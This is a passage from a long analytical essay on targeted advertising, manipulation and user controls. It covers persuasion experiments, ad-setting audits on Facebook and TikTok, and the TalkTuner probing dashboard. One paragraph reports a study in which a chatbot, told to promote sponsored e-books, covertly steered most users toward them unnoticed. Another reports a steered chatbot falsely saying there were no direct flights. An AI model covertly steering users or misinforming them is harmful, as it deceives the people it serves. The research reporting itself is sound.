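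Suppose, finally, that the influence is hidden but harmless, and Tom would have bought the same bicycle chain anyway. Susser and colleagues answer this case with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own flat even if a decorator would do it better. People care about making the choice themselves as well as about the result. This argument is convincing for a choice of career but a bit strained for a bicycle chain, and Susser and colleagues concede that people may tolerate more outside influence as consumers than as voters.

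*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), by Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, examines systems that use AI to analyse people's data and deliver interventions that shape what they do. Benn and Lazar consider objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and find each one weaker as a complaint about how a company treats a single user than as a complaint about the whole arrangement. Most ads change very little for the person who sees them, but a few companies can shift the behaviour of entire populations by small amounts, and it is hard to say what gives them the right to do it. The argument depends on whether a slight push to each of a billion people wrongs anyone in particular. If Benn and Lazar are correct, Ruth's switch might take her out of the system's reach, but it would leave the company's power over everyone else unchanged.

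### Does a profile make persuasion stronger?

The fourth step of the argument is an empirical claim that researchers have partly tested. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached about 3.5 million people. They inferred personality from the pages people had Liked. In one campaign, a beauty retailer showed women either a loud, sociable ad or a quiet one. Women whose inferred personality matched the ad they saw bought about 50% more than women whose inferred personality did not.

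However, that campaign led to only 390 purchases among the roughly 3.1 million women it reached, or about 12 per 100,000. At that rate, a 50% advantage means roughly 15 buyers per 100,000 people instead of 10. An advertiser would be very pleased with that increase, but it is less alarming as a measure of how the ads affected any one woman's agency.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson (2018) then objected to the design. Matz and colleagues had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system chose who within each audience saw which ad, based on predicted response. The loud ad and the quiet ad therefore probably went to different kinds of women, and that difference, rather than a match between message and personality, may have produced the extra sales. A clean test would randomly assign each person to an ad. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was very unlikely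 to explain their results. Even so, the same problem could affect any experiment run through an ad platform.

Experiments with language models avoid the problem because the researchers control which opponent each participant talks to. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate a set topic online against either another person or GPT-4, a model several generations behind today's. In some debates, the opponent also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead over humans was too small to distinguish from chance.

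The 81% result does not prove that personal data makes AI persuasive, though people often cite it as proof. It compares a machine that has the data with a human who does not, and the plausible range is wide, from 26% to 161%. For an inference setting, the relevant comparison is between the same machine with and without the data. Those two results can be too close to separate even when only one is clearly above zero.

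*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reports three much larger experiments, with nearly 77,000 participants in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

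Political opinions are not purchases, and both studies tested only the use of a profile to change the message. The delivery model mostly leaves the ad unchanged and uses the profile to choose who sees it.

A profile can therefore be very valuable to an advertiser while doing little to change anyone's mind. None of these findings shows anything close to the mass modification of behaviour that Zuboff describes. A narrower worry remains, because a system that targets people likely to respond will also target those who respond for bad reasons, such as a gambler who is trying to stop.

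Selling inside a chatbot conversation may work differently. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro (2026) let about 2,000 people pick an e-book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. About 22% of the people who used the search page chose a sponsored book, against 61% of those whose chatbot was told to promote them. Most did not notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. This closely fits the definition of hidden influence, and it required no stored profile, only what people told the chatbot they liked to read. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers therefore protects people from this kind of influence, which the "Personalize ads" switch could not do.

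A switch can help against manipulation that exploits a personal weakness. If the system no longer uses Tom's history, it cannot time ads to his Sundays. But the switch does not help against lies or manipulation that exploits weaknesses everyone shares. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission set out a preliminary case against Meta over scam ads, which it says people in the EU have seen billions of times (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The remedies it proposes include checking who the advertisers are and making scams easier to report, but not profile controls.

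### Being classified

Advertising can also hurt people it fails to persuade. In *The Slow Violence of Surveillance Capitalism*, Wu, Bice and colleagues (2023) asked 1,275 American adults whether a targeted ad had recently left them feeling violated. The 420 who said yes took the main survey, and 315 of them described what had happened. The researchers sorted these accounts into four overlapping harms: psychological distress, loss of autonomy, constrained behaviour, and harm from ads that single out a personal trait or a painful past experience.

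Only a few participants said that ads had made them buy things they did not need. Far more of the problems came from what the ads implied or revealed about them. One person looked up flooring for their mother and then kept seeing ads from flooring companies. Another, who is transgender and has not told their colleagues, was scrolling on their phone before a meeting when an ad with a large trans pride flag filled the screen. They no longer open their phone when colleagues are in the room.

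The accounts of constrained behaviour are the most informative about agency because they describe things people stopped doing. One participant booked therapy online, saw ads about depression and post-traumatic stress, and now books only by telephone. Another looked up headstones for a grandmother and then saw ads that reminded them of the funeral several times a day, until they no longer wanted to search for anything. Although no ad persuaded either of them, both lost the easy use of a tool they had relied on, which for the first participant was a route to medical care.

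Weight-loss ads are a particularly bad case. A member of an anonymous eating disorder forum told Wu and colleagues that such ads were a constant reminder of their restrictive eating. In *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Liza Gak, Seyi Olojo and Niloufar Salehi (2022) interviewed people with histories of dieting and disordered eating, and found that the ads lowered their self-esteem and deepened their anxieties about food and exercise. Participants also fought back against the ads. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may read a lot about food and weight, and may well click on a diet ad. The delivery model can predict that click correctly but has no means of distinguishing this person from an ordinary customer.

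People classify each other all the time, but an ad system's guesses persist, and it may reveal them to people nearby. A customer whom a shop assistant misjudges can correct the assistant or leave, and the assistant's guess will not follow them to work.

These self-reports cannot show how common the harms are. Wu and colleagues deliberately recruited people who already felt violated, all from the United States and all through a website that pays for survey answers, and the survey prompted them to describe their emotional reactions. Participants had to guess why an ad had appeared, so a menopause ad may have reached a woman only because of her age. People also notice ads that touch on something sensitive and forget the rest. Several participants were convinced that their phones listened to their conversations, a belief that journalists and researchers have repeatedly debunked. Someone who leaves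 their phone in another room because of that belief has lost something, as Wu and colleagues insist, but turning off inferences would not remove the fear, because inferences did not cause it.

In the other cases, inference settings address roughly the right problem, because the harm comes from using a guess and a setting can stop that use. But personalisation is usually on by default, so the person shown headstone ads learns that they need the setting only after the ads have begun.

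### What relevant ads do for people

Many people see targeted ads every day without suffering these harms, and some benefit from the ads. Defenders of advertising, such as Jerry Kirkpatrick in *In Defense of Advertising* (1994), hold that people learn from ads what is for sale, which lets them choose between products and makes firms compete. Targeting extends these benefits to products that few people want. A workshop that makes bicycles for riders with one arm could not afford television ads, but it can afford to reach a few thousand likely customers. In Raz's terms, such an ad gives a person an option they did not know they had.

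The hardest case for both sides is a survey participant who had once misused opiates and saw ads for a treatment programme. They objected only to how Facebook had selected them, not to the programme or the company behind it. A defender of targeting can fairly say that the same ad might save the life of someone still using opiates, and a critic can fairly reply that people should be able to put that part of their past behind them. A good setting would serve both the person still using and the person who wants to move on, as long as the latter can find it.

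Advertising also funds free services, which give people who cannot afford a subscription tools they would otherwise use less or do without. Access to search, maps and messages lets people do more, which is a gain in agency on almost any account.

The argument from payment supports advertising in general, but it supports profiling only to the extent that profiled ads bring in more money than contextual ones. The argument from information is strongest when an ad tells people something new, and weak when a guitar shop follows someone across unrelated websites with ads for more guitars. Neither argument depends on secrecy. The bicycle workshop would lose little if its ads came with an honest explanation of why they appeared.

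### The capture of attention

An ad-funded service has a reason to keep people looking, because it can then show them more ads. In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), James Williams, who worked at Google before turning to philosophy, argues that the resulting distraction can harm people in three ways. It can stop them from doing what they meant to do in the next ten minutes. Over months, it can pull them away from the person they meant to become. At worst, it wears down the reflection and self-control they need to work out what they want at all. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who fights the craving and gives in, fits the second harm quite well.

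Autoplay and endless feeds may damage agency, but this is a separate charge from manipulation, at least as Susser and colleagues define it. They discuss how Uber lines up a driver's next trip before the current one ends, much as streaming services start the next episode. This may put pressure on drivers, who need a moment to decide whether to go home. But drivers can see what is happening, so Susser and colleagues do not count it as obviously manipulative. Autoplay and endless feeds are just as visible to users.

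Sceptics reply that people have always lost evenings to novels and television, and that "addiction" is a medical word for doing something one enjoys. The best evidence partly supports each side. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some of them to cut down for a few weeks and gave others an app in which they could set their own limits. The paid group kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests habit. Those with the app cut their use by about 16% without being paid to, which suggests that they had been using it more than they wanted. The economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, which is a lot of unwanted time but leaves roughly two-thirds that is not a failure of self-control.

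The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published on 10 July, accuses Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the Commission, these features put users into an "autopilot mode" and feed compulsive use, and Meta disregarded information about how long minors spend on the apps at night. People can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those that are on by default for teenagers. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen breaks, and make recommendations less geared to engagement. Meta can still contest these preliminary findings, but a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

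The finding is more than a political gesture, since it rests on Meta's own documents, a review of the research and interviews with experts, but the body that made the accusation will also judge it. Julian Morgan, in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), agrees that compulsive design is a serious harm but thinks the legal basis is weak. The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It does not define addictive design or mention autoplay, and the Commission has not used its power to issue guidelines on the subject. Morgan expects that a binding decision could take until 2027 or later, and he reads the announcement, like a similar one about TikTok in February, as an opening bid in a negotiation. He adds that talk of addiction draws attention to individual psychology and away from the advertising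 that pays for the design.

Inference settings hardly affect any of this. If Ruth turns off personalised ads on Instagram, the next video still starts by itself and the feed still has no end. The recommendations that keep her watching also draw on her behaviour, but the ad setting does not cover them. She could correct every label in her profile and still lose just as many evenings. Turning off personalised ads might even make things slightly worse, because if the service earns less from each ad, it could make up the difference by showing her more of them.

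## Whether changing a profile changes the ads

Companies offer ad settings as a way to change the ads people see, so it is hardly fair to fault the settings for not stopping autoplay. A setting works only if it changes the ads, and it can alter a person's profile page without doing so.

### One label among several clues

Suppose a delivery model is predicting whether Ruth will click on a pram ad. It adds up the evidence in log-odds, then uses the logistic function to convert the total into a probability. Everyone starts at −7. Ruth gets 0.2 for the label "parenting", 1.2 for her visit to the baby-goods site, 0.8 for her age and sex, and 0.9 for her likeness to people who have bought prams. Her total is −3.9, a predicted click rate of 1.98%. Someone with none of these four attributes has a predicted rate of 0.09%.

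Suppose the auction ranks ads by bid times predicted click rate. The pram shop bids $2 a click, and Ruth's predicted click rate is 1.98%, so a thousand showings to her are worth about $40 (1,000 × 1.98% × $2). The best rival ad is worth $20 per thousand showings. Ruth now deletes "parenting" from her settings.

| What the model can use | Log-odds | Click rate | Value per 1,000 showings | Beats the $20 rival? |
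|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four clues | −3.9 | 1.98% | $39.7 | Yes |
| All except the label | −4.1 | 1.63% | $32.6 | Yes |
| All except the label and the visit | −5.3 | 0.50% | $9.9 | No |
| Age and sex only | −6.2 | 0.20% | $4.1 | No |
| None of the four | −7 | 0.09% | $1.8 | No |

Deleting the label lowers the ad's value by about 18%, but Ruth still sees the same ad. The ad would have changed if she had also cleared the visit, or if she had used a switch that stopped the model from using her behaviour at all. Whether deleting a label changes the ad depends on how much other evidence remains.

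If the rival ad had been worth $35, deleting the label would have been enough to make the pram ad lose. Ruth's phone may trigger hundreds of these auctions a week, and some will be that close, so even a weak label control should slightly reduce the number of pram ads she sees. But if the company retrained the model without the label, the other clues would probably gain weight, because they carry much of the same information. A model that learns directly from a person's sequence of actions may not use the label at all.

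Researchers outside a company cannot see the weights in its delivery model. They can, however, press the button and count the ads.

### The test of "See less"

Castleman and Korolova tested this on Facebook in early 2024. They recruited 201 users: 110 parents living with a child under ten, and 91 people who had dieted and listed health and fitness as a hobby. The parents were to test the topic "Parenting" and the others "Body Weight Control", because people had complained of distress from ads on both subjects. Participants shared 3,868 ads from their feeds in three rounds about a week apart, with up to eight ads each in the first round and up to seven in each of the other two.

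Many participants, 62 in the parenting group and 79 in the weight group, saw no relevant ads at first. The researchers asked them to visit the websites of advertisers such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, so that Meta would have some sign of interest. In the next round, 46 randomly chosen participants in the parenting group and 28 in the weight group marked "See less" on their topic. Everyone else left the setting alone and served as a control group. The researchers then scored every ad by hand as related to the topic (1), somewhat related (0.5) or unrelated (0), and averaged the scores to get each group's share of related ads.

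| Round | Parenting, control | Parenting, "See less" | Body weight, control | Body weight, "See less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.0% | 16.3% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Straight after | 12.3% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| About a week later | 19.1% | 13.9% | 16.1% | 11.4% |

Castleman and Korolova measured each person's change from the first round to the last and compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the changes and checks whether those in one group tend to be larger. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this big if the button did nothing, was 0.229 for parenting and 0.129 for body weight. Both are above the threshold of 0.1 that they had set, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. Adjusting for the four tests they ran raised the p-values to 0.305 and 0.258. They concluded that the control is ineffective.

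I don't think the numbers quite support that. The people who pressed "See less" did better than the control group on both topics. Their share of parenting ads fell by 2.4 percentage points, while the control group's rose by 6.1. Their share of weight ads rose by 7.6 points, while the control group's rose by 13.2. If those gaps were real, "See less" would have prevented about a third of the related ads, which is a worthwhile effect.

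The study was too small to show whether changing a profile changes the ads. Each person shared only seven ads in the last round, so a single extra nappy ad moved that person's score by 14 points, and the groups that pressed the button had only 46 and 28 members. A non-significant result in a study of this size is compatible with no effect or a fairly useful one. The gap could equally be due to chance, because the parenting group that pressed the button started with more related ads than its control group, and an unusually high starting figure tends to fall on its own.

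Automated accounts can gather far more ads than volunteers can. *From Scroll to Sale*, a 2026 audit of TikTok ads, for example, collected 12,608 in one of its two studies. But a bot has no history of dieting or raising children, and that history is what matters here.

Someone who asks to see less about parenting and then browses a nappy brand's website has given Meta two conflicting signals, and it is not absurd for the system to act on the newer one. Castleman and Korolova reply that people keep using the web after changing a setting, and that this should not weaken the setting. That seems right for Ruth, who may need to look at prams again next week. Hannah, whose pregnancy ended, might avoid such sites, and the button might work better for her than it did in the study. The visits do not bias the study's comparison much, since the researchers sent people from both groups to the sites.

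Castleman and Korolova suspected that "See less" would reduce related ads less for people whose age and sex already suggest the topic. Among those who pressed it for parenting, the share of related ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else (p = 0.021, or 0.085 after adjustment). This fits the invented example fairly well, and is what one would expect if age and sex were enough to keep the ads coming without the label. But the researchers did not find the same pattern for body weight (p = 0.995). They also compared only people who had pressed the button, so the women aged 25 to 45 might have seen more parenting ads that fortnight anyway.

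Even on the most generous reading, about one ad in seven was still about parenting a week after people had asked Meta for fewer such ads, though Meta had told them they might still see some. That may be acceptable to someone mildly bored by parenting ads, but someone who wants them to stop cannot tell Meta so through this control.

### What the explanations leave out

If a setting fails, an explanation of the ad might still help the user find a better setting, so Castleman and Korolova also collected the "Why am I seeing this ad?" text for every ad. They sorted the texts into those that named an interest, those that named an activity such as a website visit, and generic ones, which gave only details such as age, gender, language and a location no narrower than the United States.

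The researchers first looked at local ads, such as those for a nearby clinic or a house for sale in a particular town. These ads were presumably targeted by location, yet 67% came with only a generic explanation, while 17% had one that named an interest and 16% had one that named an activity. Most explanations for ads on the two test topics were also generic, even for people who had asked to see less of those topics.

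If a clinic gave Meta no criteria beyond "adults in the United States" and let the delivery model find the patients, a generic explanation would accurately describe the clinic's choice but omit the decision that put the ad in front of this person. Castleman and Korolova read the 67% as a sign of AI-selected audiences, though they acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell, because Meta does not disclose which ads use such audiences.

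Meta uses machine learning for part of the explanation. Dent (2025), in *Profiling by Proxy*, a report for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, quotes Meta's statement that the insights come from models that "mirror our ads delivery models". Meta adds that the insights don't cover every factor. So the user sees a second model's estimate of what the delivery model relied on. This may be the best explanation anyone can give of a model with trillions of parameters, and it is more than many companies offer. But a user can only act on an explanation that includes something she can change, and she can't change being over 18 or living in the United States.

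### Labels that come back

Castleman and Korolova followed people for a couple of weeks. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, had earlier followed one woman for two months. Working with the researcher Piotr Sapieżyński, it analysed more than 2,000 Facebook ads shown to a young mother whom it calls Joanna. One of her parents had died of cancer, and health was a painful subject for her. About a fifth of the ads concerned health, and Facebook had given her 21 health-related interest labels, among them "oncology" and "genetic disorder", according to EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021). (EDRi is a European network of digital rights groups to which Panoptykon belongs.)

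When Joanna switched those labels off, the ads aimed at them disappeared. But Facebook then inferred new labels, such as "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging", and after two months the number of disturbing ads had nearly returned to its original level. Ads about parenting dropped when she asked for fewer, then increased again, and the labels "Parenting" and "Childcare" appeared on her list.

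Joanna's is a single case with no control group, so the volume of health ads may have shifted for reasons unrelated to her settings. The case is much better evidence about labels than about ads. She removed labels and the system produced more, as one would expect if it infers them again from behaviour that she has not deleted and, as the mother of a toddler, cannot help repeating, such as looking up children's fevers.

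The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove Sensitive Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (2022) reported that after Facebook withdrew a number of sensitive targeting options early that year, advertisers could still reach almost exactly the same users through some of the remaining options. Facebook's own tool had been suggesting "BET", a television channel, and "Essence", a magazine, to advertisers who searched for "African American culture".

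Google's labels also change often. Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, gave 158 Americans a browser extension that copied their Google profile page after every fifth website they visited. In one week, the number of entries changed at least 28 times for half of the participants. Most new interests were refinements of existing ones, such as "genetics" for a person who already had "neuroscience". Someone who edits her profile is therefore correcting only its contents at that moment, and nothing on the page indicates this.

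Labels for gender and age are more accurate than labels for interests. Reitinger and colleagues found that Google had the right gender for 95% of the people to whom it assigned one, and the right age band for 89%, up from about 75% at best in data from 2016. It was wrong about all four non-binary participants. For *Quantity vs. Quality*, published in 2019, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues collected the profiles of 220 people in Pakistan and the United States from Google, Facebook and two data brokers (companies that trade in personal data). Facebook listed an average of 524 interests per person and Google 42. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of a random sample of their own labels.

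For some labels, the companies probably know much less than people fear. But the model that delivers the ads need not use the list of labels, so it can be accurate even when the list is poor. Bashir and colleagues also found that the last hundred days of browsing could explain fewer than 9% of the interests Facebook listed for a typical participant. People who took precautions, such as clearing their cookies, had profiles about as large as everyone else's. Much of the data behind the profiles must have come from other sources, including activity on Facebook.

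Google may infer some interests that it doesn't show on a user's profile page. Reitinger and colleagues ran their own classifier over the sites people visited and judged 12% of the resulting interests sensitive, compared with 3% of those Google displayed. Google had trackers on sites in every sensitive category. Users can't tell from their profiles whether Google declines to make sensitive inferences or makes them without showing them. Bashir and colleagues cite two older audits in which Google seemed to let advertisers target sensitive traits that its settings page left out.

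*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) reports a clear success for Google's settings page. The researchers tested it with AdFisher, a program they built to run experiments with automated browsers. When their simulated users removed interests, the ads changed, and the researchers concluded that the page gave people "a degree of choice". Setting a simulated user's gender to female instead of male also changed the ads, in a way they considered discriminatory. Castleman and Korolova's audit came ten years later, and their explanation for its result suggests that such controls became less effective as machine learning replaced labels. But the two audits looked at different companies, and nobody ran the same test on one platform before and after the change.

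### A button that works

Three audits from 2026 examined TikTok. The most encouraging, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested the feed of recommended videos rather than the ads, but both rely on the same sort of behavioural prediction. One of the researchers, Sapieżyński, also ran the Facebook study of Joanna.

The researchers set up automated accounts on simulated phones and gave each an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Within 200 videos, 44.5% of the cooking accounts' feed was about cooking, against 8.5% for an account that showed no interest in anything. The researchers then copied an interested account's viewing history into several new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could then behave differently. This made the comparison much cleaner than one between human volunteers, no two of whom have the same past.

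In a trial with cooking videos, they made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. At that rate, about ten presses per account were enough. These accounts watched each video before marking it, so watching did not cancel the effect of marking. In fifteen further runs across all three topics, marking usually reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did, though in five runs the two worked about equally well.

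The researchers next had some of the accounts stop objecting and watch the videos again. The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs where the account had only skipped videos, but in 5 where it had pressed "Not Interested". The earlier press protected most of the accounts, including four of the five interested in betting. Kaplan and colleagues call the topic's return relapse, and whether it counts against TikTok is debatable. A person who starts watching cooking videos again has most likely changed her mind, and a feed that ignored this would be irritating. But when someone trying to give up betting watches betting videos again after asking not to see them, the feed can give the lapse more weight than the request. In Frankfurt's terms, it then follows his first-order desire.

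A similar button worked much less well for Joanna. Panoptykon's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* ("Worried about your health?", 2023) describes a second study that year, in which she received more than 2,500 suggested posts on Facebook in just under two months. Of these, 1,416 dealt with the illnesses and deaths she wanted to avoid. She pressed "don't want to see this" on every such post for a week, and it made no difference. Sapieżyński's explanation is that her history still looked like that of people who engage with such posts, and that pressing the button was itself a form of engagement.

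The TikTok result shows that a button doesn't have to fail in this way. Each tap of "Not Interested" apparently gives the system that ranks the videos a specific example of what the person dislikes. "See less" of parenting is a single instruction about a category, and the ad delivery model may never receive it in a form it can use. This is an outsider's guess. A company also has less reason to resist a request about videos, since it can show a different one, whereas a refused ad may be the one that would have earned the most.

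A platform can switch off profiling for ads when it has to. European law forbids large platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether TikTok complies, using six automated accounts that posed as minors and adults with matching interests. TikTok complied for the ads it formally sells, showing the minors' accounts none that followed their interests. But their feeds also carried other commercial videos, such as creators promoting a product with or without a disclosure, and these matched the minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than formal ads matched the adults' interests.

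The ban therefore has an effect, but only on content that meets the definition of an ad. A switch controlled by the user would presumably have the same limit. It may also have side effects. *From Scroll to Sale* mentions earlier research in which users with more private settings received many more ads, perhaps because each ad shown to them was worth less.

### Changing the estimate inside a chatbot

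All of these controls work from outside the model, by deleting inputs or sending the system a complaint. In principle, a setting could change what the model has inferred about a person. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a chatbot prototype with such a setting. It displays the chatbot's running estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation, and the user can change it.

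The chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, is an open model that Meta released in 2023. It has no form with four boxes to fill in, so any estimate of the user has to be somewhere in its activations, the list of 5,120 numbers that each layer produces as it reads a conversation. To find that estimate, the researchers trained simple classifiers called probes. A probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights, adds up the results and applies the logistic function, much as the delivery model in the pram example did. If a probe can correctly identify the user as, say, an adolescent from the activations alone, the activations must contain that information.

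Training a probe requires conversations in which the user's characteristics are known. Few real conversations have reliable labels, so the researchers had language models play users with assigned characteristics and generated about 13,900 conversations. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) to the end of each conversation and recorded the activations at that point. The probes identified the right category in 94% to 98% of the conversations they had not been trained on.

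A chatbot's activations can contain information about the user that the chatbot doesn't use. Similarly, a label on an advertising profile page can be correct without affecting the ads. Chen and colleagues tested whether the chatbot uses the information by changing its activations. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations along it should make the model behave as though the user were older, richer or better educated. The change is calculated as new activations = old activations + N × direction, where N sets its size.

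A made-up example with two activations instead of 5,120 shows the arithmetic. Let the activations be (0.5, 1.0) and the direction for "parent" be (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying position by position and adding gives 1.1, which the logistic function turns into a 75% estimate that the user is a parent. With N = −2, the activations become (−0.7, −0.6), the sum becomes −0.9 and the estimate falls to 29%. All the model's later computations use the altered activations.

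In the real system, the researchers applied a push of N = 8 to ten of the model's layers for every word of the answer. They used a second set of probes, trained on the activations at the end of the user's own message, where the model is preparing to answer the request rather than guess a characteristic. For each characteristic, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated pairs of answers with the estimate pushed in opposite directions. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to the right kind of user. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 80% to 93% when the researchers steered with the original probes.

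Some of the changes were unpleasant. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then used the dashboard while planning a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine with the chatbot. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, well below the accuracy on the artificial conversations. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man who had not mentioned his gender kept getting advice about dresses, and the dashboard showed him that he had been classified as female. When he changed his status to "low", the suggested length of his trip to the Maldives dropped from ten days to eight. One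 woman found that she got better answers when she set her gender to male.

Participants rated their wish to use the controls at 6 out of 7 on average. Five found it uncomfortable to watch a machine assess them, though one participant said that if the estimate existed anyway, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it. Three worried that companies would use such estimates for advertising.

The study had only 19 participants, nearly all of them students or researchers, so it cannot show how the general public would use a dashboard. The questions were on topics where the characteristic was likely to matter, and an AI judged the results. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the model represents each characteristic independently, so that changing its estimate of a user's socioeconomic status would not affect its estimate of their education. This may well be false. Still, when users changed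 an estimate, the answers changed immediately and in the expected direction. The audits of ad labels did not find such a clear effect.

### What an ad system would need

Few commercial products offer a dashboard for editing an inferred advertising profile. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), an audit of 30 AI products, lists an opt-out from ad personalisation in 10 of 23. Opting out cuts off the whole profile, whereas a dashboard would let a person correct one mistake and still see ads based on the rest, such as ads for bicycles.

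To build a control like TalkTuner's for ads, a company would first have to find a direction for "expecting a baby" in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent users. It would need some users it knows are or aren't expecting, either because they have already said so or because the company asked them. The embeddings are private, so only the company or an auditor it gave access to could do this. TalkTuner was possible because anyone can download the chatbot and inspect its activations.

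The company would then have to show that moving a user along this direction changes which ads win, by running auctions with and without the change. In the pram example, if the model can reach the same prediction through the visit, the age band and the likeness to other buyers, removing one direction would leave those routes in place. The researchers could search for further directions and remove those too, but each removal would also take away information that has nothing to do with babies, and Ruth might stop seeing ads for garden furniture.

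The correction would have to last as the model changes. A delivery model constantly receives new data on users' behaviour and is repeatedly retrained, so the direction that represented "expecting a baby" in May may represent something else in June. TalkTuner handles a small version of this problem by reapplying the push at every word while the user keeps the setting pinned. An ad system would need to store the request itself, "do not treat me as pregnant", and enforce it again on each version of the model. Meta would have to do this for each of the hundreds of models that serve its ads.

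Users should probably not be able to change every estimate. OpenAI predicts which accounts belong to minors so that it can keep ads away from them, and a fourteen-year-old who could edit that prediction could pass as an adult.

A cruder method avoids most of these difficulties. The company could leave the model alone, sort the ads by topic, and remove every ad on a topic the person has refused from their auctions before the ranking starts. The model's reasons for thinking Ruth a good prospect for a pram would not matter. Sorting is no longer hard. Kaplan and colleagues used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to decide from the accompanying text whether TikTok videos were about cooking, fitness or betting, and it agreed with four human judges about 94% to 96% of the time. Ads should be easier to sort, since advertisers want people to know what they are selling. Meta already removes ads from the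 auction when they break its rules.

In the example, Ruth's slot would go to the $20 rival, and the platform would give up an ad that its own model rated at nearly twice as much. The filter would also leave the inference in place. Meta could still use the estimate that Hannah had been pregnant to choose ads for family cars, life insurance or counselling, which a filter for prams and cots would not catch. The filter may be good enough for someone who objects to the ads, but someone who objects to the guess has to use the broad switch. That stops the company from using the behaviour behind the guess, but it removes the relevant ads along with the painful ones.

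## Whether people can find, understand and freely refuse

A person needs the broad switch to stop a company from making guesses about her. To use it, she has to know that it exists, understand what it will do and be able to accept the consequences. Companies mostly leave this work to their users, an arrangement that legal scholars call privacy self-management. Its best-known critic, the law professor Daniel Solove, thinks it would fail even if every company explained its practices honestly.

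### Too many companies, too many combinations

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Solove starts with problems that better design might reduce. People do not read privacy notices, misunderstand the ones they read, and answer differently depending on how a question is worded. He then turns to problems that even a patient, well-informed person could not overcome.

Ruth uses hundreds of websites and apps, each with its own notice and settings. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American would need about 200 hours to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every site she visited. Adjusting settings is quicker, but at three minutes per service, Ruth would still need ten hours for 200 services, and she would have to start again whenever the companies changed the settings.

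Even with the time, Hannah, whose pregnancy ended, would have to judge each disclosure by what a company might later combine it with. She might have read an article about folic acid, bought unscented soap and looked up buses to a hospital. None of these reveals a pregnancy alone, but together they might. To decide sensibly whether to disclose the soap purchase, she would need to know what the company already held, what it would collect next year and what its model would have learned to infer by then, which the company doesn't know either. The benefit of agreeing also comes at once, while any harm comes later and is hard to trace to one decision.

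Solove does not conclude that the state should decide for everyone, because many people, like Tom, are happy to share their data and a ban would override their choice. The dilemma in his title is that consent protects people badly, but a government that stopped relying on it would have to take some decisions away from them.

Designers can reply that Solove counts decisions nobody needs to make separately. Ruth holds one or two opinions about advertising data, not 200, and software could pass them on for her. Global Privacy Control, a browser setting, sends a signal with every page request telling the site not to sell or share her data. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* attributes the failure of two earlier schemes to the lack of any enforcement. Some American states now enforce Global Privacy Control, and California will require every browser to include it from 2027.

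Turning profiling off by default would help still more. It would protect people who never open a settings page, and companies would have to persuade users to switch it on. A broad refusal also avoids much of the problem of combinations. Hannah cannot foresee what a company will infer from soap and bus times, but she doesn't need to if she can tell it to use none of her behaviour for ads.

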